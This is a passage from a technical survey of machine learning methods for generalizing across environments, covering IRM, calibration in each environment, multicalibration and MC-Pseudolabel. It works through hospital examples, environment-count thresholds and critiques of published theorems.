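The second set of conditions also requires the spread of the outcomes around the prediction to be the same in every environment. This gives another equation per environment and lowers the number of environments needed when there are many spurious features. With five causes and twenty spurious features, a developer would need 21 environments instead of 27.

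This theorem does not cover the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, because all the example's averages are zero and its label noise changes between environments. Wald and colleagues point out that one can treat stable effects of the label mathematically as if they were causes, which extends the theorem to the full causal graph with all three groups of inputs.

### Comparison with invariant risk minimization

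Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, had already analyzed IRM in the same classification model, where the spurious features share one variance within each environment. For a single score, IRM's constraint again requires m_i/v_i to be the same in every environment.

They prove that IRM fails with d_sp or fewer environments if the spurious means are linearly independent. In that case there is a vector p of length 1 and a number r with

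p·μ_i = r σ_i² in every training environment

because this is a system of at most d_sp linear equations in d_sp unknowns. Given the label, the combined feature p·x_sp has mean y r σ_i² and variance σ_i². It therefore adds 2r(p·x_sp) to the log odds in every training environment, even though its distribution varies. A classifier that uses this combination along with the stable features meets IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the best classifier using only stable features. It is also calibrated in every training environment, so d_sp environments are too few for calibration as well.

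Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, extend this to covariance matrices of any shape. If there are at most d_sp environments and the means are linearly independent, some non-zero vector u satisfies

uᵀΣ_i u = u·μ_i in every training environment

This is the ratio condition with t = 1 and no weight on the stable features. If half of the patients are ill, the predictor sigmoid(2u·x_sp) is perfectly calibrated at every training hospital, even though it uses only spurious features.

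Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with more than d_sp environments and under two conditions they call mild, every linear representation satisfying IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features. Wald and colleagues compare this with their own special case and conclude that calibration needs one more environment than IRM, d_sp + 2 instead of d_sp + 1. They suggest that minimizing the loss makes up for the missing environment.

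The worked example contradicts this. It has one spurious feature and two environments, which should be enough for IRM. But the classifier with s = 2x_ns + x_sp satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the classifier that uses only the stable feature, so minimizing the loss favours the wrong classifier.

The example violates one of the two conditions, which requires a certain ratio to differ between at least two environments. The ratio is computed for each environment from the variances and from the coefficients that express its spurious mean in terms of the others. In the example it is −1 for both environments. With exactly d_sp + 1 environments whose means span all d_sp dimensions, the means satisfy only one linear relation, which gives every environment the same ratio, so the condition always fails. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe such failures as having measure zero, which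 is not true for this number of environments. Small changes to the means and variances in the example would change the spurious weight but not remove it. The proof for IRM therefore also needs d_sp + 2 environments, so IRM does not have the supposed advantage over calibration.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their threshold on simulated data with three stable and six spurious features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy with the stable features, and nearly 100% with the spurious ones as long as the spurious features kept the same relation to the label. In five runs, when the spurious features were reversed, IRM did about as badly as ERM with up to six training environments and far better with more than six. This agrees with their threshold but doesn't conflict with the example, because with seven environments the remaining spurious solution is an isolated point, which gradient-based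 training could easily miss. Training was also unstable, and often ended at the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty and the learning rate carefully.

### Criteria that need fewer environments

A developer in the worked example could have spotted the spurious feature with only two environments. Among ill patients, the spurious feature has variance 2 in one environment and 1 in the other, while the stable feature has variance 1 in both. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) turns this comparison into an algorithm. Among patients with the same label, the algorithm finds the directions in which the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, then fits a classifier to those directions. Comparing means requires d_sp + 1 environments, but comparing covariances requires only two, however many spurious features there are, because in this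 model a change of variance affects all of them at once.

Chen and colleagues allow for covariance matrices with a random component. Their algorithm works in rounds, each with a new batch of environments. In every round it keeps the largest set of directions whose covariances match across the batch, which removes roughly half or more of the remaining spurious directions. The number of environments needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of d_sp.

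| Criterion | Covariance of spurious features | Sufficient number of environments |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (Wald and colleagues) | σ_i² times the identity | d_sp + 2 |
| Calibration (Wald and colleagues) | any | more than 2d_sp |
| IRM (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | σ_i² times the identity | d_sp + 1 as stated, d_sp + 2 after correction |
| Matching means (Wang and colleagues) | σ_i² times the identity | d_sp + 1 |
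| Matching covariances (Wang and colleagues) | σ_i² times the identity | 2 |
| Matching in rounds (Chen and colleagues) | partly random | on the order of log d_sp |

All of these numbers hold only for typical environments, in the sense that each result excludes certain coincidences.

The matching methods need fewer environments but rely on a stronger assumption, that stable features have the same distribution among ill patients at every hospital. Smoking violates this assumption, because a hospital with more smokers will usually also have more smokers among its cancer patients. A matching method would then discard smoking as if it were a technician's mark. Calibration allows the causes to vary across hospitals, as the regression theorem shows, and even forces the predictor to use them.

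### Finite samples and approximate calibration

Wald and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems apply only to linear models with unlimited data, and consider them more a motivation than a full justification for the method. A small change to the example shows that the guarantee depends on exact calibration. Let a third training environment have a spurious mean of 4y and a variance of 2.9 instead of 3. The three environments are now in general position, and a perfectly calibrated classifier must ignore the spurious feature. But the classifier with s = 2x_ns + x_sp is still almost calibrated in the third environment, where its probabilities are off by at most about a third of a percentage point. With 1,000 patients at a score of 0.88, the standard error of the observed frequency is one percentage point, so the developer would not notice the miscalibration. The classifier's accuracy under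 the reversed feature is still 67%.

Neither theorem bounds the spurious weights in terms of the remaining calibration error. The example suggests that any such bound would have to depend on how much the environments differ as well as how many there are.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate this dependence for a related problem, finding the stable directions in a linear-Gaussian regression model. Let there be q stable directions, and let γ measure how much the relation between the spurious features and the label varies across the k environments. The number of samples needed from each environment is then proportional to

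q·d_sp / (k γ²)

Below about half of the critical number, no method is reliable in the worst case. If the environments differ half as much, the developer needs four times as many samples from each. The formula assumes that every spurious direction varies by a comparable amount, and the condition for this requires at least d_sp + 1 environments. The formula also assumes that the problem is well behaved near the correct solution, so it doesn't follow from the Gaussian model alone.

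In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that the method correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Their standard set-up had only four environments for 16 spurious features. Four could be enough because each input was either wholly stable or wholly spurious, and the method could examine the inputs one at a time. If the inputs mix stable and spurious features, as pixels usually do, a developer cannot count on examining them one at a time to work.

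A model with more parameters than training examples can fail even when it has enough environments. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, study linear classifiers with two training environments that differ only in the strength of one spurious direction. The variances are equal, so with unlimited data two environments would be enough for the ratio condition to eliminate the spurious direction. But they prove that when there are far more dimensions than training examples, there are cases where any method that separates the training data with a positive margin has at least a 99% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong at least half the time in some environment. In the same cases, a two-stage method that does not fit the training data perfectly can reach an arbitrarily low error.

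A classifier that fits the training data perfectly can give every ill patient in that data a probability of illness near 1 and every healthy patient a probability near 0. It then looks calibrated on those patients at every training hospital, whatever features it uses. The developer therefore has to measure calibration on patients from the same hospitals who were left out of the training data.

The number of environments that suffices for linear models would not carry over to neural networks, even with unlimited data. In the linear model, a single ratio per environment determines how every score relates to the outcome, so each new environment removes one degree of freedom. A flexible model can ignore the spurious features in regions of the input space that contain training patients and still rely on them elsewhere.

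## Multicalibration: extending the result beyond a list of environments

In the results so far, the developer checks calibration in each training environment on a list. Multicalibration replaces the list with a family of groups, which may overlap and need not match where the data came from. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that multicalibration is equivalent to invariance for the right family of groups, and they built a training method on this result.

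### Groups as weights

Multicalibration began as a fairness criterion. A lender can be calibrated on a poor community by giving every member the community's average chance of repaying, but this shuts out the members who would repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes calibration on every group in a large family, such as all sufficiently large groups that a small decision tree can pick out from the records. If one of these groups consists of likely repayers, the community's average score is too low for them and fails the requirement.

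The true probabilities are calibrated on every such group, so a multicalibrated predictor always exists. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that post-processing can make any predictor multicalibrated with essentially no increase in squared error.

Let h(x) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Calibration on the group then means that, for every score v,

E[h(X)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] = 0

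Later work lets h take any real value, so that it acts as a weight. Suppose a classifier gives every patient at hospital A a score of 0.3. Half of the patients smoke, and 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers are ill, so the classifier is calibrated. At hospital B, 80% of patients smoke, with the same rates of illness for smokers and non-smokers. To make the records from A resemble B, give smokers the weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and non-smokers 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted error is

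0.5 × 1.6 × (0.4 − 0.3) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.3) = 0.06

This equals the error at hospital B, where 36% of patients are ill. The weight h is a density ratio, meaning how common each kind of patient is in the target relative to the source. If the family contains this h, a developer can detect the error at B in advance, using only data from A.

### When only the inputs shift

The example assumes that the rate of illness for a given set of inputs is the same everywhere, a situation called covariate shift. Kim, Kern and colleagues used multicalibration in *Universal adaptability* (2022) to estimate averages in populations without labelled data. The usual method, propensity weighting, estimates a density ratio for each new population. They instead trained one predictor on the source data for a family of possible ratios, then averaged its predictions over any target population.

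Their main theorem needs only a weaker condition called multiaccuracy, which does not look at each score separately:

|E[h(X)(Y − f(X))]| ≤ α

If h is the true density ratio, the weighted averages of Y and the prediction f(X) equal their averages in the target, so those target averages differ by at most α. If the family contains only an approximation to the ratio, the bound grows with the approximation error. Calibration at every score in the target requires the full condition, with the expectation taken at each score.

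Kim and colleagues tested this on 15-year mortality, with 20,050 people from one American health survey as the source and 19,738 from another as the target. The table gives errors in percentage points for some of the groups they examined:

| Group | True rate in target (%) | Source rate used unchanged | Propensity weighting | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
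| Age 18–24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Age 75+ | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| White | 18.70 | 18.55 | 3.53 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Hispanic | 10.18 | 8.20 | 1.73 | 2.91 | 1.55 |

Multicalibration reduced the random forest's error in group averages for 11 of 12 demographic groups, but not for people over 75. This error can be small even when individual predictions are poor.

The family of weights has to fit the shift. In a second test, on voting, Kim and colleagues created artificial shifts of increasing strength. A version that searched for errors with decision trees did well when a tree generated the shift, but had considerable error when a logistic model generated it. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) reach the same conclusion through a more general analysis that also covers several source populations. They find that pushing multicalibration too far can increase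 the prediction error, and recommend stopping the algorithm early.

Wu and colleagues extend the guarantee from averages to individual predictions. If the family is rich enough, a multicalibrated predictor's squared error is within 3γ of the best possible in every target environment that differs only in its inputs. But for a predictor with m distinct scores, the theorem requires a squared calibration error of at most γ⁶/(256m²). With ten scores and 3γ = 0.03, that limit is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small to verify with any realistic sample.

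### Why the groups must depend on the label

Multicalibration with weights that depend only on the inputs does not rule out classifiers that rely on the technician's mark. In the earlier example, half of the patients at each hospital are ill, and the mark matches the patient's condition in 90% of cases at A, 80% at B and 85% in the pooled data. If the mark is the only input, a classifier that outputs 0.85 for marked patients and 0.15 for unmarked ones gives the true pooled frequencies. It is therefore multicalibrated for every h(x), although it relies entirely on a spurious feature.

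Wu and colleagues let the weight depend on the label too. For hospital A, the density ratio relative to the pool is:

| Marked patients | Share of all patients at A | Share of the pool | Weight h(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.45 | 0.425 | 1.06 |
| Healthy | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.67 |

The weighted error among marked patients is now 0.05, because the frequency at A is 0.90 and the score is 0.85. With the corresponding weight for hospital B, the error is −0.05, so the classifier fails the test.

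They call f α-approximately multicalibrated if, for every h in the family, the square of E[h(X, Y)(Y − v) | f(X) = v], averaged over the scores v, is at most α. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that the family contains the density ratio of every target that the developer wants to cover. No relabelling g of the scores can then reduce the squared error in any of these targets by more than 2√α. The proof has three steps:

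1. The average absolute weighted error in the source is at most √α, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares.
2. When h is the density ratio of a target, this weighted error equals the average absolute calibration gap in that target.
3. Write a relabelled score as v + η(v), where η(v) lies between −1 and 1. Relabelling changes the squared error by −2E[η(f(X))(Y − f(X))] + E[η(f(X))²]. The first term can lower the error by at most twice the calibration gap, and the second can't lower it at all.

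The bound is loose. In the example α is 0.0025, so the theorem allows an improvement of 0.1, but the best relabelling at hospital A reduces the squared error only from 0.0925 to 0.09. The factor of 2 is also unnecessary. The error decomposition in Lemma 1 shows that the largest possible improvement is the average squared gap. Since no gap exceeds 1, this is at most the average absolute gap, which is at most √α.

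Like calibration, the condition does not require sharpness. A constant score of 0.5 meets it for both hospitals in this example.

### Approximate multicalibration and approximate invariance

Theorem 3.4 applies this to a list of environments, with the pooled data as the source. A predictor is α-approximately invariant if, in each environment, no other function of the same representation has a squared error lower by more than α. Let D be the share of the pooled data that comes from the smallest environment. The theorem states that:

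- a predictor that is α-approximately multicalibrated for the environments' density ratios is 2√α-approximately invariant, if each value of the representation has its own score
- a predictor that is α-approximately invariant is √(α/D)-approximately multicalibrated for those ratios

The proof of the second statement bounds the weights by 1/D but then mistakenly uses √(1/D) where its lemma requires 1/D, so the stated bound can fail when α is larger than D. Suppose a hospital supplies 1% of the data, its patients' scores occur nowhere else, and those scores are all off by 0.2. Then α is 0.04 and the stated bound is 2, but the multicalibration error is 4. A direct calculation gives the correct bound, α/D, which is tighter than the stated one when α is smaller than D.

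Lemma 1 covers only exact invariance, which no finite sample can establish. Theorem 3.4 shows that if calibration errors in the training environments are small, adjusting the predictor for any one of them alone can improve it only slightly there. Wu and colleagues also describe their result as stronger because it requires multicalibration on only a single source distribution. For a list of environments, this is mostly a change of notation, since step 2 above shows that the condition for environment e's ratio is calibration in e. The developer still needs to know which hospital each record came from to estimate the ratios. The result extends beyond a list of environments because the family can include ratios for targets that supplied no data, if the developer is willing to assume what those targets look like.

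If a predictor is exactly multicalibrated for two weights, it is also exactly multicalibrated for every linear combination of them, by the earlier argument about combinations of environments. For example, the hospital where the mark matches in only 10% of cases has the ratio 8h_B − 7h_A. If multicalibration is only approximate, large coefficients like these can magnify the errors. The classifier's errors for marked patients are 0.05 with h_A and −0.05 with h_B, so its error at this third hospital is 8 × (−0.05) − 7 × 0.05 = −0.75. It gives marked patients there a score of 0.85, but only 10% of them are ill.

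### The price of richer groups

The true frequencies are multicalibrated for any family of weights that depend only on the inputs, but when weights depend on the label, there may be no multicalibrated predictor. Wu and colleagues give the example h(x, y) = y. For a binary label, this weight keeps only the ill patients, so the predictor must be calibrated at a hospital where everyone is ill, which means giving every ill patient a score of 1. Giving everyone a score of 1 would meet this requirement but fail ordinary calibration. To meet both requirements, a predictor must identify every ill patient without error, which is impossible when the labels are noisy.

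They prove that the largest family of weighting functions for which a given calibrated predictor is multicalibrated consists of the linear combinations of density ratios for distributions in which it is still calibrated. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing which distribution shifts to guard against.

This choice trades accuracy against invariance. Suppose the developer wants to rely on smoking and signs of disease. One set of weights depends only on these features and the label. Multicalibration for this set makes the predictor at least as accurate on the source as the best predictor based on those features. A second set changes how the marks are distributed among patients with the same features and label. Multicalibration for that set keeps the predictor invariant when marking practices change. If the developer also relies on the marks, the second set contains only constants, which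 offer no protection.

### The MC-Pseudolabel algorithm

When the data include environment labels, Wu and colleagues train a classifier to predict the environment from the input and the label together. Dividing its output P(e | x, y) by the environment's share of the data gives the density ratio, and the grouping functions are linear combinations of the classifier's outputs. When there are no environment labels, they instead use the squared error of a simple preliminary model. This gives hard cases more weight, on the assumption that they come from a neglected subpopulation.

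MC-Pseudolabel then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a predictor f by ERM and sort its scores into bins.
2. Within each bin, fit a linear regression of the labels on the grouping functions. The fitted values are called pseudolabels. If f is already multicalibrated, the grouping functions are uncorrelated with the label within each bin, so each pseudolabel is just the bin's score.
3. Train a new f to predict the pseudolabels from the inputs alone. This step is necessary because a new patient arrives without a label.
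4. Repeat until the difference between the predictor's squared error and that of the pseudolabels stops shrinking.

The method works when the pseudolabels are less correlated with the spurious feature than the original labels are, so that each new predictor relies less on that feature. The method needs no penalty weight, unlike most competing methods. If the final difference in step 4 is at most α/B, the output is α-approximately multicalibrated for all grouping functions whose square is at most B.

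Wu and colleagues prove convergence to the best predictor based on the stable features when all variables are jointly Gaussian and the grouping functions already encode which features are stable. Each round multiplies the spurious weights by roughly M. The stable features leave some of the label's variance unexplained, and M is the fraction of it that the spurious features explain, so stronger spurious features take longer to remove. For example, if the label is a stable feature plus noise of variance 15, and the spurious feature is the label plus noise of variance 1, M is 15/16 and the spurious weight takes about 11 rounds to halve.

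The algorithm can get stuck when the labels are binary. In the example with the mark as the only input, all patients in a bin have the same input, so the grouping functions take one value for the ill and another for the healthy. The regression then reproduces the labels perfectly, which leaves the predictor unchanged. The algorithm therefore never reaches the constant predictor 0.5, which is multicalibrated. Wu and colleagues limit their theory and experiments to regression and leave classification to future work.

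### Trials on income, poverty and ship-power data

One simulation had nine causes and one spurious feature, whose coefficient was 1.25 and 0.75 in the two training environments and −1 in the test environment. MC-Pseudolabel roughly matched the lowest error the competing methods reached at their best penalty settings.

Wu and colleagues then used three real datasets. The income data come from the US census, with groups of occupations as environments and other occupations as the test. The poverty data are satellite images, with urban and rural areas as environments and new countries as the test. The score on the poverty data is the lower of two correlations between predicted and actual wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas.

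The researchers tried 20 random settings for each method. They repeated this three times for income and used five splits of the countries for poverty. They chose the best setting either with held-out data from the training environments or with target data, which a developer would not normally have. Competing methods included IRM, Group DRO (which minimizes the loss in the worst environment) and CLOvE, Wald and colleagues' method, which adds a calibration penalty for each environment to the training loss.

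| Method | Income error, chosen on training environments | Income error, chosen on target | Poverty correlation, chosen on training environments | Poverty correlation, chosen on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 ± 0.009 | 0.452 ± 0.012 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |
| IRM | 0.466 ± 0.002 | 0.465 ± 0.002 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.08 |
| Group DRO | 0.481 ± 0.035 | 0.433 ± 0.013 | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 0.42 ± 0.12 |
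| CLOvE | 0.455 ± 0.005 | 0.450 ± 0.005 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.51 ± 0.06 |
| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.411 ± 0.011 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.51 ± 0.08 |
| ERM trained on target data | | 0.332 ± 0.001 | | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

The income result is the most convincing. With settings chosen on the training environments, MC-Pseudolabel closed 38% of the gap between ERM and a model trained on the target, compared with 21% for CLOvE. On the poverty data, its advantage over ERM was 0.02, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.07. Those errors are partly due to some splits being harder for every method, but the difference is still too small to count as evidence.

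The ship data have no environment labels. The task is to predict a merchant ship's power consumption, and the test data come from different times and wind speeds. MC-Pseudolabel had an error of 1.61 ± 0.20, compared with 1.92 ± 0.23 for ERM and 1.69 for the two best competitors. When the researchers chose settings using target data, one of those competitors did slightly better, at 1.49 against 1.52. These differences are also within the noise. Across settings, MC-Pseudolabel's error on the source strongly predicted its error on the target, which was not true of ERM. This may be a more useful finding, because it would make it easier to choose settings without target data.

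### Later work with unlabelled target data

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) presents a method that outputs a set of labels meant to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. The method relies on a classifier that predicts which environment an input came from. If this classifier is multicalibrated over all test environments, the set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with the chosen probability in each of them.

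Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, allows the relation between inputs and labels to change, as Wu and colleagues do, but uses unlabelled target data instead of assumed density ratios. Let f now output a yes-or-no answer, and let c be any classifier in a reference family. The shift multiaccuracy error is the largest value, over all c, of

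P_target(f(X) ≠ c(X)) − P_train(Y ≠ c(X))

The error rate of f in the target is at most this quantity plus λ, the smallest sum of training and target error rates that a single c can achieve. This holds because f can be wrong only where c is wrong or where the two disagree. The bound omits a term that older bounds included, the training error of the best classifier in the family. But λ depends on the target's labels, so a developer cannot measure it.

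In the earlier Gaussian example, the classifier based only on the stable feature is wrong in about 7% of cases in every environment, so λ is at most about 0.13 if the family contains that classifier. The classifier that also uses the spurious feature is wrong in 33% of cases in the third environment. The two must therefore disagree on at least 26% of patients there, so the shift multiaccuracy error is at least 0.19. A developer could detect this without any diagnoses from the new hospital, but would need its patients' records.

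## Where the argument breaks down

Requiring calibration in every training environment can fail to exclude a spurious feature when a classifier can tell from the input which environment a case came from. It can also exclude a stable feature when environments differ in how common the label is, for reasons that the inputs don't capture. Researchers disagree about whether this is the right kind of invariance to require, and any kind can fail when a model fits its training data perfectly.

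### When the input reveals the environment

Suppose each hospital's scanner prints its own stamp on the film, so that the environment E is a function of the input X. Let f(x) = E[Y | X = x], the frequency of illness among patients with input x. Then, for every training hospital e and every score α that occurs there,

E[Y | f(X) = α, E = e] = E[ E[Y | X] | f(X) = α, E = e ]

= E[ f(X) | f(X) = α, E = e ] = α

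The first line holds because X contains the hospital, and the second because E[Y | X] is f(X) by definition. So f is calibrated at every training hospital, whatever features it uses.

In the earlier example, half of the patients are ill, and the technician's mark matches the patient's condition in 90% of cases at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. With the stamp as a second input, f outputs 0.9 or 0.1 at A and 0.8 or 0.2 at B. It is calibrated at both, although it relies on the mark and uses it differently at each. If hospital C has the same scanner as A but its marks match in only 10% of cases, the classifier is wrong about 90% of the patients there.

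Without the stamp, calibration at A and B would have carried over to C, because C's distribution was 8 times B's minus 7 times A's. With the stamp, that combination would give films stamped A a negative probability, so the guarantee covers only ordinary mixtures of A and B. Adding training hospitals doesn't help if each has its own stamp.

A calibration penalty doesn't help either. No function of the inputs has a lower squared error than f, so ERM with enough data and a flexible model will find f, where the penalty is already zero. The assumption that a network can recognize the hospital is realistic, as the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues showed.

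*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* gives a bound on how close ordinary training comes to calibration in every group. Let L(f) be the expected squared error of f, and L* that of the best predictor that knows both the input and the group. The average calibration gap is then at most

4√(L(f) − L*)

The factor of 4 is unnecessary for squared error, because the gap is at most the average distance between f and the best predictor, and the average squared distance is L(f) − L*. An excess error of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1. If the input reveals the group, the excess comes only from limited data and a limited model, so it shrinks as the data and model grow.

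The same paper tested this with logistic regression on census records of 48,842 people, predicting whether each earned more than $50,000. The scores were calibrated by gender and by race. Leaving the group attribute out of the inputs made calibration only slightly worse, and the confidence intervals for the groups still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. Good calibration in each training environment may therefore mean only that ordinary training went well.

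The theorems for linear models escape this objection because a linear classifier cannot use the mark differently at each hospital. Code the mark and the stamp as 1 or −1, and consider

f = sigmoid(a · mark + b · stamp + c)

Calibration requires log odds of ±2.2 at hospital A and ±1.4 at hospital B. The mark's weight a is the same at both hospitals, and the stamp can only add a constant, so the classifier is calibrated only if a is zero. To use the mark and stay calibrated at both, it would need the product of mark and stamp, which a small neural network can compute. The theorems also assume Gaussian inputs, from which the environment can never be inferred with certainty.

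### When the environment changes the rate of illness

Consider a test that is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients at every hospital. It is as stable as a symptom can be. Bayes' rule gives:

| | Patients who are ill | Positive tests | Chance of illness if positive | Chance of illness if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Hospital B | 10% | 18% | 0.50 | 0.012 |

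A positive test would need a score of 0.9 at A and 0.5 at B, so a classifier based on the test is not calibrated at both. No classifier that uses only the test can be, because a calibrated classifier's average score equals the rate of illness. With score a for a positive test and b for a negative one, this requires 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5 at A and 0.18a + 0.82b = 0.1 at B. These equations give a = 1.125, which is not a probability.

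Wald and colleagues can reply that their causal graph excludes differences in illness that no recorded cause explains. The theorems then still hold, but they apply in fewer settings. In the ovarian tumour data, for example, the share of malignant tumours varied widely between hospitals. Such differences can come from referral practices, which rarely appear in a patient's record.

Slavutsky and Blei (2026) point out in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* that differences in diagnostic criteria have the same effect. If two hospitals would label the same patient differently, in general no representation of the input makes the label independent of the hospital.

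In practice, developers penalize miscalibration instead of requiring exact calibration, and a classifier trained with such a penalty may still use the test. With equal numbers of patients from A and B, the pooled frequencies are 0.79 for a positive test and 0.05 for a negative one. A classifier that outputs these frequencies has a calibration error of 0.08 at each hospital, compared with 0.20 for one that gives every patient the pooled rate of 0.3.

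The greater danger is that when rates of illness differ between hospitals for unexplained reasons, the penalty favors features that identify the hospital. If the film also has a scanner stamp, the classifier can use it to output 0.9 for a positive test and 0.1 for a negative one at A, and 0.5 and 0.012 at B, which brings the calibration error to zero. At a new hospital with A's scanner and B's rate of illness, it would then give patients with a positive test a score of 0.9, when only half of them are ill.

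A developer can look for signs of such a difference in the calibration curves. A positive test multiplies the odds of illness by 9 at both hospitals, and a negative test divides them by 9. On the log-odds scale, the curve for B is therefore the curve for A moved down by 2.2. By contrast, if a mark matches in 90% of cases at A and 80% at B, one frequency falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the other rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The pattern is only suggestive, because a change in how technicians use marks could also shift the whole curve.

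Slavutsky and Blei model the shift directly. In their random-intercept model for a binary label, the log odds of illness at hospital e are

β·f(x) + γₑ, with γₑ drawn from N(0, σ²)

where a neural network computes f(x) and γₑ is the hospital's own adjustment. For a new hospital, the model averages over the possible values of γₑ. This aims at good predictions on average over new hospitals, and it gives up on calibration at each one. The form suits the test exactly, apart from a constant, because only the intercept differs between A and B. However, the model also assumes that the inputs are unrelated to γₑ, whereas positive tests are more common where illness is. In their experiments, the model outperformed methods that seek invariance, including CLOvE.

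They also derive what invariance can cost. Let I denote mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The information about Y lost by replacing X with f(X) is

I(Y; E | f(X)) + I(Y; X | E, f(X)) − I(Y; E | X)

The last term does not depend on f. Methods that seek invariance reduce the first term, which is the dependence on the environment. This can increase the second term, which is the information that would still help a doctor who knows the hospital.

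Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*. If unstable features add information about the label in every environment, the best predictor that uses them beats the best one restricted to stable features in each environment. This follows almost directly from the assumption, and the best predictor may differ between environments. At a hospital where the mark is usually wrong, the best predictor treats it as evidence for the opposite diagnosis, but a developer cannot know to do this without labelled data from that hospital.

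### Which independence to demand

Calibration in every environment implies sufficiency, meaning that Y is independent of E given f(X). The test fails sufficiency but satisfies separation, meaning that f(X) is independent of E given Y. Ill patients have the same distribution of scores at every hospital, and so do healthy patients.

Conversely, a classifier that uses smoking can be calibrated at both hospitals but violate separation. In the earlier example, 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers are ill at both hospitals, and half of the patients at A and 80% of those at B smoke. A classifier that outputs 0.4 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers is calibrated at both. But smokers make up 67% of the ill patients at A and 89% at B, so the classifier outputs 0.4 for a larger share of the ill patients at B.

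| What differs between hospitals | Input used | Sufficiency | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who smoke | Smoking | Holds | Fails |
| Rate of illness, for unrecorded reasons | Test | Fails | Holds |
| Only how marks relate to illness | Test | Holds | Holds |

When the rate of illness is the same in every environment, separation implies sufficiency, because the rate and the distribution of scores given the label together determine the frequency of illness at each score. The converse is false. In the worked example with Gaussian features, the calibrated classifier that used the spurious feature gave ill patients an average score of 6 in one training environment and 5 in the other, so it would have failed a test of separation.

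When the rates differ, calibration and separation are incompatible unless prediction is perfect. Fairness researchers proved this in 2017, and a version with averages takes only a few lines. Let a be the average score of ill patients and b that of healthy patients, both the same at every hospital, as separation requires. At a hospital where a fraction q of patients are ill, calibration requires the average score to be q:

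qa + (1 − q)b = q, so (1 − q)b = q(1 − a)

This can hold for two different values of q only if a = 1 and b = 0. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* adds a lower bound on how much a nearly optimal predictor violates separation. The bound grows with the difference in rates and with the noise in the labels. In the paper's experiments, more training data reduced the violation of sufficiency but not that of separation. The violation of separation is large for the classifier that uses the test and the scanner stamp, whose average score for ill patients is 0.82 at A and 0.45 at B.

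Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the causal structure determines which independence to demand. They start from a stricter requirement, counterfactual invariance. Let Z be an attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to z. They require f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every z and z′. Nobody observes both versions of an input, so they derive conditions that ordinary data can test:

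- If the label causes the input, f(X) must be independent of Z given Y.
- If the input causes the label, and Z and Y share a hidden common cause, f(X) must be independent of Z outright.
- If the input causes the label, and Z and Y are related only because of how cases entered the data, f(X) must again be independent of Z given Y. This case also requires the association to be purely spurious.

None of these conditions is sufficiency. However, Z is an attribute that varies within a single environment, such as the tone of a review, so the conditions do not transfer directly to hospitals. Veitch and colleagues find that the first condition carries over if environments differ in the common cause of Y and Z, though they call the match essentially a coincidence. Their guarantee for new environments assumes that the distribution of Y is constant, and under that assumption separation implies sufficiency.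 For symptoms, then, their result requires more than calibration but does not contradict it.

They tested two penalties on a language model trained on Amazon reviews. In data where the label causes the text, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about Z. Reversing the alteration changed 1.4% of predictions under the best setting of the penalty for dependence given Y, and 2.8% under the best setting of the penalty for outright dependence. When the model predicted whether a product was clothing, the outright penalty made predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. These tests support the claim that a mismatched penalty can do harm, but none of them included a calibration penalty.

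A predictor can pass such a test without being counterfactually invariant. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that conditional independence has no implications for how close a predictor is to counterfactual invariance. Suppose the input contains Z and an unrelated coin flip, and the classifier outputs 1 when the two match. Its output is independent of Z, with or without conditioning on Y, but changing Z changes every prediction.

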